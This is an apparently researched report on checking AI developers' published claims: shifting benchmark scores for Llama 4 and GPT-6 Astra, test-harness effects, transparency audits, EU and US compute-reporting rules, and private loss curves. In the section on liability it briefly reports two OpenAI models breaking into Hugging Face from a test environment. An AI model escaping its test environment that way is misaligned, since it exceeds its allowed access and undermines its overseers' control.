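When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, the version it had entered on a public leaderboard was not the version people could download. Many independent testers also failed to reproduce Meta's benchmark scores, according to Briefly's *Yann LeCun*. But on GPQA Diamond, Epoch AI's score for Llama 4 Maverick was only 2.8 points below Meta's, a difference well within chance variation.

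Meta denied boosting its scores by publishing results from an internal version, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*. Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks* reports that Meta's Ahmad Al-Dahle blamed the failed reproductions on differences between cloud services. Hosting faults do lower outsiders' scores, so these differences could explain some of the failures, but they can't explain why the leaderboard had a different version.

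Yann LeCun gave another account when he left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, telling the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit", as quoted by The Decoder. He said the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*.

Suppose Aldine, the hypothetical company from earlier, has two versions of a model. The first scores 70% in mathematics and 60% in conversation, and the second scores 62% and 68%. If Aldine publishes 70% and 68% under one name, both measurements are accurate, but neither version achieved both. An outsider who downloads the first version will confirm the mathematics score but get a conversation score 8 points below the published one. A match on one benchmark, such as GPQA Diamond, is therefore no evidence about the others.

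LeCun's statement makes selective reporting the most likely cause of the Llama 4 gaps. He was a senior insider, and the admission reflected badly on a company where he had worked for more than a decade. But he was also leaving for his own start-up and harshly criticized Meta's AI operation, and in the published quotations he doesn't specify which scores he meant or how much they rose. Nobody has published the internal test records that would confirm the cause.

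### The changing scores of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with a web page of benchmark scores. Forlini compared copies of the page in an internet archive and found that several numbers had changed within hours. The table compares some of these changes with the launch page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, as it stood on 5 September. GPT-5.6 Sol was OpenAI's previous model and Claude Fable 5.1 was Anthropic's latest.

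| Model and test | First archived copy | Changed to | 5 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, internal hallucination test (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, internal hallucination test | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78%, then 83% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, recent ExploitBench tasks | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |

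An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the checkpoint, harness and run. The spokesperson said the company had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of the performance available to users.

The changes in FrontierMath scores look large because the test is small. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* has 43 problems, 41 of them private, so each private problem is worth 2.4 points. Fable 5.1's successive scores correspond to 36, 32, 34 and then 36 problems solved, so its fall of nearly ten points was a difference of four problems. Sol's temporary fall was a difference of one. Even so, the edits briefly doubled Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 from four problems to eight, because Astra's score stayed at 97.6%, or 40 of 41.

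The hallucination figures are harder to interpret. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that the system card, OpenAI's technical report on the model, gave barely any details about this test and omitted the number of questions. Without that number, an outsider can't tell whether chance could explain the change from 4.2% to 2%. Two runs of the same model could easily differ that much on 200 questions, but almost never on 2,000. Sol's rate fell by a similar amount at the same time, which suggests that OpenAI changed the grading or set-up for both models.

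OpenAI gave a reason to doubt each of its two ExploitBench scores for Sol, 11.5% and 5.5%. OpenAI built this version of the test, which measures whether a model can turn 20 recent software flaws into working attacks. The company told Forlini that the 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy. In a footnote on the 5 September page, it wrote that the 5.5% was an artefact of a 300-turn limit, which customers on the highest setting would not face. Astra's 39% is about three and a half times the higher score and seven times the lower one.

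Not all of the edits helped Astra. On HealthBench Professional, a medical test, OpenAI raised the scores of two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5.1 by 1.5 points and Claude Opus 5 by 1.9. OpenAI had run that test on the Claude models itself, so it may have been correcting its own work. It also printed Artificial Analysis's overall index, on which Astra scored lower (61.2) than Fable 5.1 (65.7).

By 5 September, most of the disputed numbers had returned to their original values. That fits a rushed launch at least as well as a plan to inflate Astra's scores, though it's impossible to tell which from the archived copies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) documents later revisions better, in a dated change log that includes a 22 September correction to HealthBench values produced by a misconfigured test.

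### Two accurate scores on ARC-AGI-3

OpenAI's most prominent claim for Astra was a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. The score reflects how few moves a model needs compared with people. ARC Prize ran the model itself and published results from two harnesses in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
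|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harnesses differ in how much the model can remember. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, leaving a record of past moves and brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI's version kept the reasoning and summarised long histories instead of cutting them. On the public games, this raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the amount of text it generated to a sixth.

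The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet allows general settings of this kind, which are open to every customer, but rules out harnesses built for the benchmark. ARC Prize now reports scores from both the standard harness and the adapter because they measure different things. The harness compares models through the same minimal interface, and the adapter tests each with the memory features its developer designed for it.

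The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% comes from differences in test conditions. Both scores are accurate, and the same outside body measured them. OpenAI said in a footnote that it had used its own harness.

Criticism of OpenAI's comparison with other models is fairer. Its table put Astra's 99.9% next to Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. Ted Sanders, who co-wrote OpenAI's July article, conceded the point in *GPT-6 Astra*, a Hacker News discussion started by kibae, and estimated that Sol would score roughly 30% with OpenAI's harness. The improvement from Sol to Astra would then be from roughly 30% to 99.9% with memory, compared with 7.8% to 62.7% without it. Both gains are very large, but smaller than the table's jump from 7.8% to 99.9%.

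The comparison between scores from different harnesses still spread. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's own launch coverage repeated it without the caveat. ARC Prize's *Results* table also mixes the two kinds of score, listing one ARC-AGI-3 figure per model with no column for the harness. It lists GPT-6 at 99.95%, evidently from the adapter, and GPT-5.6 at 7.78%, from the standard harness. By November, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all had scores above 97% in that table.

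### Re-running a test until the score improves

Reuel and Hardy used the Astra edits to raise a wider concern about "benchmaxxing", the industry's term for re-running a test under different conditions and keeping the best result. They told Forlini that companies can do this very quickly and that it helps their marketing. The archived pages show that OpenAI's numbers changed, but not how many runs it made or why it replaced any particular number.

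Picking the best of several runs raises a score even when the test conditions stay the same. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving each of 41 problems. Its score will typically vary by about 6 points between runs, and the best of five runs will average about 87%. On a test with 500 problems, the best of five would average only about 82%. Real models vary less, because they solve some problems every time and others never, but picking the best run still raises scores most on short tests.

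OpenAI discloses in a note on the launch page that its scores are the maximum at any effort level. For ARC-AGI-3, the score was 98.6% in the draft that OpenAI sent to journalists, which is the adapter score at maximum effort, while the published 99.9% is the score at high effort. The average across all six levels is 98.3%, so choosing the best added 1.6 points, much less than the 37 points between the best scores from the two harnesses.

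Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that late changes are normal because the checkpoint, harness and grading are often still changing in the days before a launch. Re-running a test is also the right response to a fault, such as a server failing during a run or the grader misreading correct answers, because the second score is then better evidence than the first.

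The two views are compatible, because honest corrections can still produce a biased score. A team has more reason to look for faults when its model does unexpectedly badly than when it does unexpectedly well. If it repairs only the faults that lowered its score, the final score will be too high even if every correction is justified. A company can reduce this bias by choosing the settings and the number of runs in advance, or by publishing every run and explaining why it discarded any. Chen makes the more modest proposal that companies report what changed in the test whenever they revise a score.

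Outside evaluators can also limit the number of attempts. ARC Prize uses a single run for each score and tells developers not to use its tests for repeated improvement. This prevents a developer from picking the best of many identical runs, but chance can still affect the score. In the standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low effort, and one run of each isn't enough to tell whether the difference was real. Repeating the runs would be expensive, since each cost between $17,000 and $50,000, well above the $10,000 cap in ARC Prize's policy.

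### Why these cases give no rate of misreporting

People investigated these scores because something looked odd or because a launch drew unusual attention. They would have been less likely to notice a score that was 3 points too high on an obscure test. Suppose companies published 1,000 scores and inflated 50 of them, five by 15 points and 45 by 3 points. If outsiders noticed only the five largest cases, they would estimate that 0.5% of scores were inflated, typically by 15 points, when in fact 5% were, typically by 3 points. Someone who looked only at those five cases could instead conclude that most published scores are inflated.

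The known cases are also biased toward scores that changed after a company had shared them. Forlini could reconstruct the edits to Astra's page because an archive had copied it several times in one afternoon, and she knew of the 98.6% draft because OpenAI had sent it to the press. If a company chooses its best run before showing anyone a number, outsiders have no earlier version to compare.

Estimating how often companies misreport scores requires a sample chosen regardless of whether the scores look suspicious, as in Epoch AI's GPQA Diamond comparison. Case reports are more useful for learning how a discrepancy can arise, and therefore which details an outsider should ask for.

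## What published and legally required reports let a reader check

A new model usually comes with a technical report or system card, in which the developer describes the model and the tests it ran. To check a figure, a reader needs details from these documents, such as the test harness used for a score or the training stages included in a compute total. Researchers have audited how often developers supply such details. Laws in the European Union, California and New York also require developers to report certain information, though much of it goes only to regulators.

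### How many claims a reader could check

*From Claim to Check* (Chaudhury, 2026) assessed whether a reader could validate 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers, using only the information released with each claim. It scored each claim on six fields, all about whether someone else could reproduce it. Only 21% of the claims, or about 13, were directly verifiable. The scores measure how well the claims were documented, not whether they were true.

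The failures had three main causes: ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test, and no access to the material needed to repeat it. McCandlish's statement about "most" of Anthropic's 2026 models is ambiguous, OpenAI's description of its hallucination test for GPT-6 Astra is incomplete, and outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's pretraining loss measurements without its private code. A developer could fix the first two problems with a few more sentences, but fixing the third would require releasing the material or giving an outsider access to it.

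The 21% figure is imprecise because it is based on only 61 claims. If they were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 13% to 33%. The uncertainty is probably larger, because claims in the same document tend to share the same gaps. The result also depends on which claims Chaudhury selected and how strict the rubric was. It is enough to conclude that most such claims are hard to check, but an average of five claims per developer is too few to rank the 12 developers.

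A larger audit gave a somewhat better result. In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule graded 412 claims from 68 model cards on the hosting site Hugging Face and 24 reports from HELM, a benchmarking project at Stanford University. Mahule rated 38.1% of the claims as well supported, 20.1% as unsubstantiated, and the rest in between. Safety claims did worse, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated. Both audits can be right because a claim can have good supporting evidence without enough detail for a reader to repeat the test. Mahule's sample also included HELM's reports, which come from an outside evaluator set up to run standard tests.

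Readers cannot check some claims, however well the developer documents them. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) calls a claim "prompt-testable" if someone can write prompts whose answers would provide evidence about it. Prompts can test a claim that a model refuses to help with a certain crime, but not a claim that the developer trained it with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, because no answer from the model would reveal how many chip-hours the training used.

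Even if outsiders reproduce a score, they may not have confirmed the claim the company bases on it. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, recommends asking what the company claims, what it tested, and what evidence connects the two. Suppose a company writes that its model "reasons like a scientist" and cites a score of 85% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test. An outsider who also gets 85% has confirmed the score, but not that the test measures scientific reasoning.

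### What developers disclose about compute and tests

The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers fewer documents in more depth. Its third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose about their main model. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time, and the companies could then contest their scores. Nine indicators concern computing and four concern capabilities.

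| Company | Compute indicators met (of 9) | Capability indicators met (of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 9 | 3 |
| Writer | 9 | 2 |
| DeepSeek | 4 | 2 |
| AI21 Labs | 2 | 3 |
| Meta | 2 | 2 |
| Alibaba, Amazon | 1 | 2 |
| Google, xAI | 1 | 1 |
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral | 0 | 1 |
| Midjourney | 0 | 0 |

On average, the companies met 26% of the compute indicators, or 12% without IBM and Writer, the only two to state the compute used for their final training run. Wan and colleagues note that developers disclosed least about the models that Epoch AI's estimates suggest took the most compute. Outside estimates are therefore scarcest for these models, where a mistake would matter most.

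Companies publish far more about capabilities than about compute, but little of it helps a reader check the results. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability results, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests. None disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, and repeating the tests can't reveal that overlap.

IBM estimated that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million: $4 million for processing data, $2 million for searching for good training settings, $2 million for the final pretraining run, and $2 million for post-training and related experiments. This breakdown lets a reader see that the final pretraining run was a fifth of the total. DeepSeek's $5.576 million figure excluded research costs, so analysts had to estimate them from other companies' spending.

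The index measures disclosure, so a false figure could earn the same point as a true one. A developer that rents its computers can even get credit for energy use without giving a figure, by explaining that it lacks the number and naming the cloud company that has it. Outsiders can also sometimes calculate compute when the developer earned no point for disclosing it. DeepSeek got no credit for the compute of its final run, but its V3 report has enough detail for an outsider to calculate the pretraining compute.

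The average score across all 100 indicators fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but the two numbers aren't directly comparable because the researchers made several indicators stricter and 55 of the 100 were new. Only seven of the 23 companies they contacted submitted their own reports, half as many as the year before. AI21 Labs' disclosures are easier to compare across the two years. The company disclosed training compute of 6.00 × 10²³ FLOP in 2024 and gave no figure in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* reports that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4.

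### The EU's duty to report training compute

The EU's AI Act requires a compute figure from developers. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should estimate the total compute before the main pretraining run starts, since they have to reserve the chips in advance anyway. If the estimate is below the threshold, they must keep monitoring their compute during training and afterwards. A notification gives the total to two significant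 figures, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and explains how the developer estimated it.

Developers may estimate compute by counting operations or by multiplying chip-hours by speed and utilisation. The estimate must, in their best judgement, be accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A developer that reports 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP should believe the true total is between 1.4 and 2.6 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI, which doesn't have the developer's logs, allows an error of a factor of three for estimates it labels "Confident".

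The guidelines also settle many of the differences in scope that make published figures hard to compare. Their general rule is to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

| Counts towards the total | Need not count |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Tests of the finished model |
| Generating synthetic data that isn't public, including discarded samples | Generating synthetic data that is public |
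| Training earlier models whose parameters went into this one | Training a teacher model used for distillation |
| | Failed experiments that only taught the staff something |
| | Training reward models, which score answers in reinforcement learning |

Gemma 3 12B had three possible compute totals, depending on how much of its teacher model's computation the analyst included. The guidelines exclude the teacher's own training, which rules out the largest total. If the teacher's predictions count as synthetic data, the middle total, 2.46 × 10²⁴ FLOP, seems to apply, though the guidelines don't directly address such predictions.

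The Commission's guidelines also treat everything the developer does after the main pretraining run as work on the same model. Aldine, the hypothetical company that published a total for its standard version but none for its more heavily trained professional version, could not present the second as a separate model to avoid counting the extra training. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

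### What the AI Office can demand

The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. The EU had amended the Act a few days earlier, but the amendment delayed only the separate rules for high-risk AI systems. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, written for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that the office can now request documents and information, evaluate a model and obtain access to it, order corrective measures, and impose fines. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for reasons that include answering a request with incorrect or misleading information. Developers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

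The office can also ask about models below 10²⁵ FLOP. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that covers computing resources and energy use, and hand it over on request. Free, open-source models may be exempt from that duty unless they pose systemic risk. The developer of an open model with a total just below the threshold may therefore not have to notify the office or keep the records that would support that total, though the office could still request information.

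The office has started to use these powers, sending its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The answers may let the regulator confirm a company's figures, but they will do little to help an ordinary reader check them, because the Commission must protect the confidential business information it obtains.

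### A model near the EU threshold

Suppose Aldine trains a smaller model with 200 billion parameters, all of them active, on 7 trillion tokens. It counts the operations:

6 × 200 × 10⁹ × 7 × 10¹² = 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is 16% below the threshold, so Aldine sends no notification. An outside analyst learns from a conference talk that the run used 8,192 H100s for 40 days, or 7.86 million GPU-hours. At the 16-bit peak speed and an assumed 40% utilisation, that comes to 1.12 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 12% above the threshold.

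The two estimates are compatible, since they agree if utilisation was 30%, at the low end of the usual range. Utilisation between 30% and 50% would put the analyst's total between 8.4 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The analyst has a reason to ask Aldine for its utilisation log, but no grounds for accusing it of breaking the law.

Suppose the AI Office requests the log and finds that utilisation was indeed 30%. It also asks about synthetic data and learns that Aldine used its previous model, also with 200 billion parameters, to write 5 trillion tokens of practice problems and solutions. Aldine kept the best tenth for training, discarded the rest and published none of it. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, so generating the 5 trillion tokens took another 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

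| What the total includes | Training compute | Compared with 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Aldine's training operations | 8.4 × 10²⁴ | below |
| Plus generating the data it kept | 8.6 × 10²⁴ | below |
| Plus generating all the data, as the guidelines require | 1.04 × 10²⁵ | above |
| Analyst's estimate from chip-hours | 1.12 × 10²⁵ | above |

Aldine should have notified the Commission. The analyst correctly placed the model above the threshold, but only by overestimating utilisation, and did not know about the discarded data. More precise information about the training run would have lowered the analyst's estimate to 8.4 × 10²⁴, wrongly placing the model below the threshold.

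The correct total is 24% higher than Aldine's figure, so the figure is within the 30% margin. That wouldn't excuse Aldine if it knew about the discarded data, because the margin covers uncertainty in an honest estimate and doesn't permit a developer to omit a quantity it knows about. If the staff who did the calculation had never heard of the data project, the omission would be a mistake. The office would need emails or interviews to tell which happened.

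Close cases like this one are more likely among mid-sized developers. Epoch AI's estimates for leading models such as Claude Opus 4 are more than ten times the EU threshold, so even a large error wouldn't bring them below it. For the companies that make those models, disputes are more likely over the 10²⁶ threshold used in US state laws.

### California, New York and the revoked federal order

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a count that includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Before releasing such a model, a developer must publish a transparency report on matters such as its intended uses and restrictions. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators took part. The law defines catastrophic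 risk as the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

Some reports go to the state instead of the public. Under SB 53, developers must tell California's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Large companies must also send it summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out that the law doesn't specify what information about internal models these summaries should contain. They propose disclosing benchmark scores for internal models and the share of internal computing those models use, with the more sensitive details going only to regulators or trusted outsiders.

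SB 53 uses training compute to decide who must report, but it doesn't require developers to report how much compute they used. If McCandlish is right that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, those models would not individually trigger the transparency report, and the state would have no routine filing to check the claim against.

California law forbids AI developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large companies also may not misstate how they follow their own published safety frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt. The ban would cover a false result from a bioweapons test, but usually not an inflated score on a programming test. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large company. A company may remove trade secrets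 from its published documents, but it must describe what it removed and keep the full version for five years.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. Large developers must publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee these developers. The state attorney general can sue over missing reports or false statements, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

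A broader federal rule, President Biden's executive order of October 2023, required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, along with the results of safety tests. It also required the owners of very large computing clusters to report each cluster's location and computing power. Officials could have compared a developer's account of a training run with the capacity of the cluster it ran on. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

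### Whether liability keeps the figures honest

One argument for trusting company figures is that companies risk more by lying than they could gain. A false figure might add a few points to a benchmark score or slightly reduce a company's legal duties, but it could also lead to a fine, a shareholder lawsuit or an order to withdraw a model. A false training compute total would also be hard to keep secret, because engineers, finance staff and the cloud company would all have records inconsistent with it.

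Mandatory reports strengthen this argument by giving opponents something to compare with a company's advertising. Cooley's *New state AI laws create dual misrepresentation risk* (2026), a law firm article, says that plaintiffs or regulators could compare the disclosures required by a California law on training data with what a company tells the public about its sources and licences. The developer xAI asked a federal court to block the law. A judge refused in March 2026, reasoning that consumers could use the information to judge a model's quality, and xAI appealed.

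Liability deters false statements only if someone might discover them. Suppose a company has worldwide turnover of €10 billion, which makes the maximum EU fine €300 million. If the company thinks the chance of discovery is 50%, its expected fine is at most €150 million. If it thinks the chance is 2%, the expected fine is at most €6 million. Under SB 53, a 2% chance of the maximum penalty for one violation is equivalent to $20,000, a negligible amount for a large developer. *Don't Trust the Process* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2026) argues that developers under competitive pressure may be tempted to misrepresent performance, and that outsiders' limited access makes this easier.

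Regulators' resources also affect the chance of discovery. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before its powers took effect. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face from a test environment. According to 高, Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of this from a company blog post. The Commission has since opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers who work with AI developers. This could raise the chance of discovery more than a few extra inspectors would, because insiders already know which records to ask for.

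The expected-fine calculation probably understates the deterrent, because it leaves out damage to a company's reputation and the personal risk to executives. The liability argument is fairly convincing for a large, deliberate falsehood in a securities filing or a formal answer to the AI Office. It is much weaker for selective reporting. If Aldine publishes only the best of its five checkpoint scores, a lawyer would struggle to call that score a false statement unless Aldine had described it as typical.

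Liability can also lead companies to publish less. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies disclose less about risks than about capabilities partly because reporting risks could expose them to lawsuits. A company that is unsure of its training total can avoid a false statement by giving no total, or by writing that "most" of its models fall below some limit. Only someone with both documents can make the comparison that Cooley describes. The AI Office can check a confidential compute notification against a company's public statements, but a customer or rival developer sees only the public statements.

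## Company measurements made on private tests

Outsiders can check a benchmark score by rerunning the test, and a compute total by comparing it with the capacity of the company's data centres. They cannot check some other company figures in these ways, because those figures come from material that only the company holds. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published the pretraining loss of their models on private code, and argued over whether companies should use such measurements to decide when to slow down. Anthropic has also published scores on an internal capability index and figures on how much code its engineers produce.

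### Calculating loss and perplexity

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads "I really like" and gives every possible next token a probability. The tester looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate", takes the negative natural logarithm, does the same for the other tokens and averages the results:

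loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

perplexity = e^loss

N is the number of tokens the model predicts, and each p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. If the model gave "really" 50%, "like" 80% and "chocolate" 25%, the three logarithms add up to −2.30, so the loss is 0.77 and the perplexity is 2.15. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 100% would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

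Loss also measures how well a model's predictions can compress a text. A program can use them to store each token in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model assigned to that token, so better predictions make the file smaller. Dividing the loss by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, converts it to bits per token.

### The OpenAI and Anthropic curves

OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's loss curve on 22 November 2026. It covers 13 models, all tested on the same text from OpenAI's own codebase, which the company had kept out of their training data. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives the latest values as 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model. From GPT-3.5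 to the unreleased model, the compressed text shrank by 26%, from 1.43 to 1.06 bits per token.

Most of that fall came in 2026. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the released models and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards.

Part of this bend could come from how OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern about the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose the negative logarithms for a file add up to 900. If the old tokenizer cuts the file into 1,000 tokens, the loss is 0.90. If the new one cuts it into 900 longer tokens and the model predicts the file equally well, the loss is 1.00. Without a correction, a change like this would hide some of the progress before 2026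 and exaggerate the later acceleration. OpenAI also acknowledges that its test text is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested the curve's shape may be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but can't rule it out.

The acceleration could also be real but temporary. The LessWrong user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once, in a model from about March 2026. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described that model in similar terms. If gw is right, the steep line reflects a backlog of research, and extending it far into the future would be a mistake.

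Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December. Loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and stayed there for the next two Sonnet models. Mythos Preview reached 0.250 in April 2026, and Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, reached 0.237. The curve also includes three unreleased models from August, September and November, with losses of 0.238, 0.231 and 0.225. According to 机器之心, Kaplan confirmed that the November model is the strongest the company uses internally.

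### Why the two curves have no common scale

Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own data and in their own units, so only the shapes of their curves can be compared. Anthropic's losses are about a third of OpenAI's, but this doesn't mean that Claude models predict text three times as well. If one company averaged over characters and the other over tokens, that alone could produce this difference.

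The choice of test text affects a model's measured loss even when the units are the same. Suppose Aldine, the hypothetical company from earlier, and a rival called Brill have trained identical models. Some tokens in any codebase are routine, such as closing brackets and repeated names, and others express new logic. Both models have a loss of 0.1 on routine tokens and 2.0 on new logic. Aldine's test code is 80% routine tokens and Brill's is 50%.

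| | Aldine's test | Brill's test |
|---|---|---|
| Loss this year | 0.48 | 1.05 |
| Loss next year if both models improve on new logic, from 2.0 to 1.6 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Fall | 0.08 (17%) | 0.20 (19%) |
| Loss next year if both models improve on routine tokens instead, from 0.1 to 0.05 | 0.44 | 1.025 |
| Fall | 0.04 (8%) | 0.025 (2%) |

The identical models get losses of 0.48 and 1.05, so the levels can't be compared. The slopes can also mislead: Brill's curve falls two and a half times as steeply as Aldine's if both models get better at new logic, but Aldine's is steeper if they get better at routine tokens. Kaplan's post treats the slopes as comparable, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), but this assumes that the same improvement would lower both losses equally. Nobody can test that assumption without running one model on both companies' code.

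The assumption makes a large difference with the real figures. From Mythos Preview to the November model, Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.043 a year, while OpenAI's fell by 0.156 a year. If equal progress produces equal absolute falls, OpenAI was improving 3.6 times as fast as Anthropic. If it produces equal percentage falls, the two were improving at about the same rate, because each company's loss fell by a little under a fifth a year.

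Comparing a company with its own past is safer, since the text stays the same. Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.018 a year from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so its 2026 rate was about 2.4 times as fast. This comparison is still rough because it uses only the end points and includes unreleased models, which appear earlier on the curve than they would if Anthropic had dated them by release. Cotra and Denain left OpenAI's unreleased model out of their fit for OpenAI.

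### The case for limits based on loss

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most methods in modern AI are ways of "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from the much simpler process of training a compressor on a very large amount of data. On this view, how fast companies build better compressors is key to understanding how AI advances. Pachocki accepts that publishing the curve tells competitors more about where OpenAI stands, but considers shared safety measures urgent enough to justify it.

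Loss has practical advantages too. It summarises broad ability in one number and doesn't reach a ceiling as quickly as ordinary benchmarks. It may signal abilities that no test has yet measured. A company can also measure it before reinforcement learning, a training stage that may bring additional risks. Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and considers it a much better guide to capability than training compute. Kaplan thinks algorithms have improved so fast that a company might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP on one model.

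Under Pachocki's proposal, a company would stop at each common limit until it could monitor its models well enough. In its post, OpenAI reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and it expects further "transformative capabilities" between about 0.70 and 0.68. At the 2026 rate, loss would fall from the unreleased model's 0.732 to 0.70 in less than three months. A measurement 0.03 too high would let a company continue for about ten weeks after it should have stopped.

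*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that Pachocki names with the proposal. Losses from different companies are hard to compare, and a loss value doesn't correspond directly to a test that someone could act on. Loss also misses advances made outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go. Larsen and colleagues, who work at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, consider only the missed advances a serious obstacle. They support the proposal but think it would work less well than other ways of slowing AI development.

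### The AECI and Kaplan's objections

Kaplan's objections rely on a second private measurement, the AECI. This is Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, a capability index published by Epoch AI. *Epoch Capabilities Index* describes how the ECI combines many benchmarks into one scale. Anthropic can use the AECI to score models that outsiders can't access, such as the November model, which scored 186.3.

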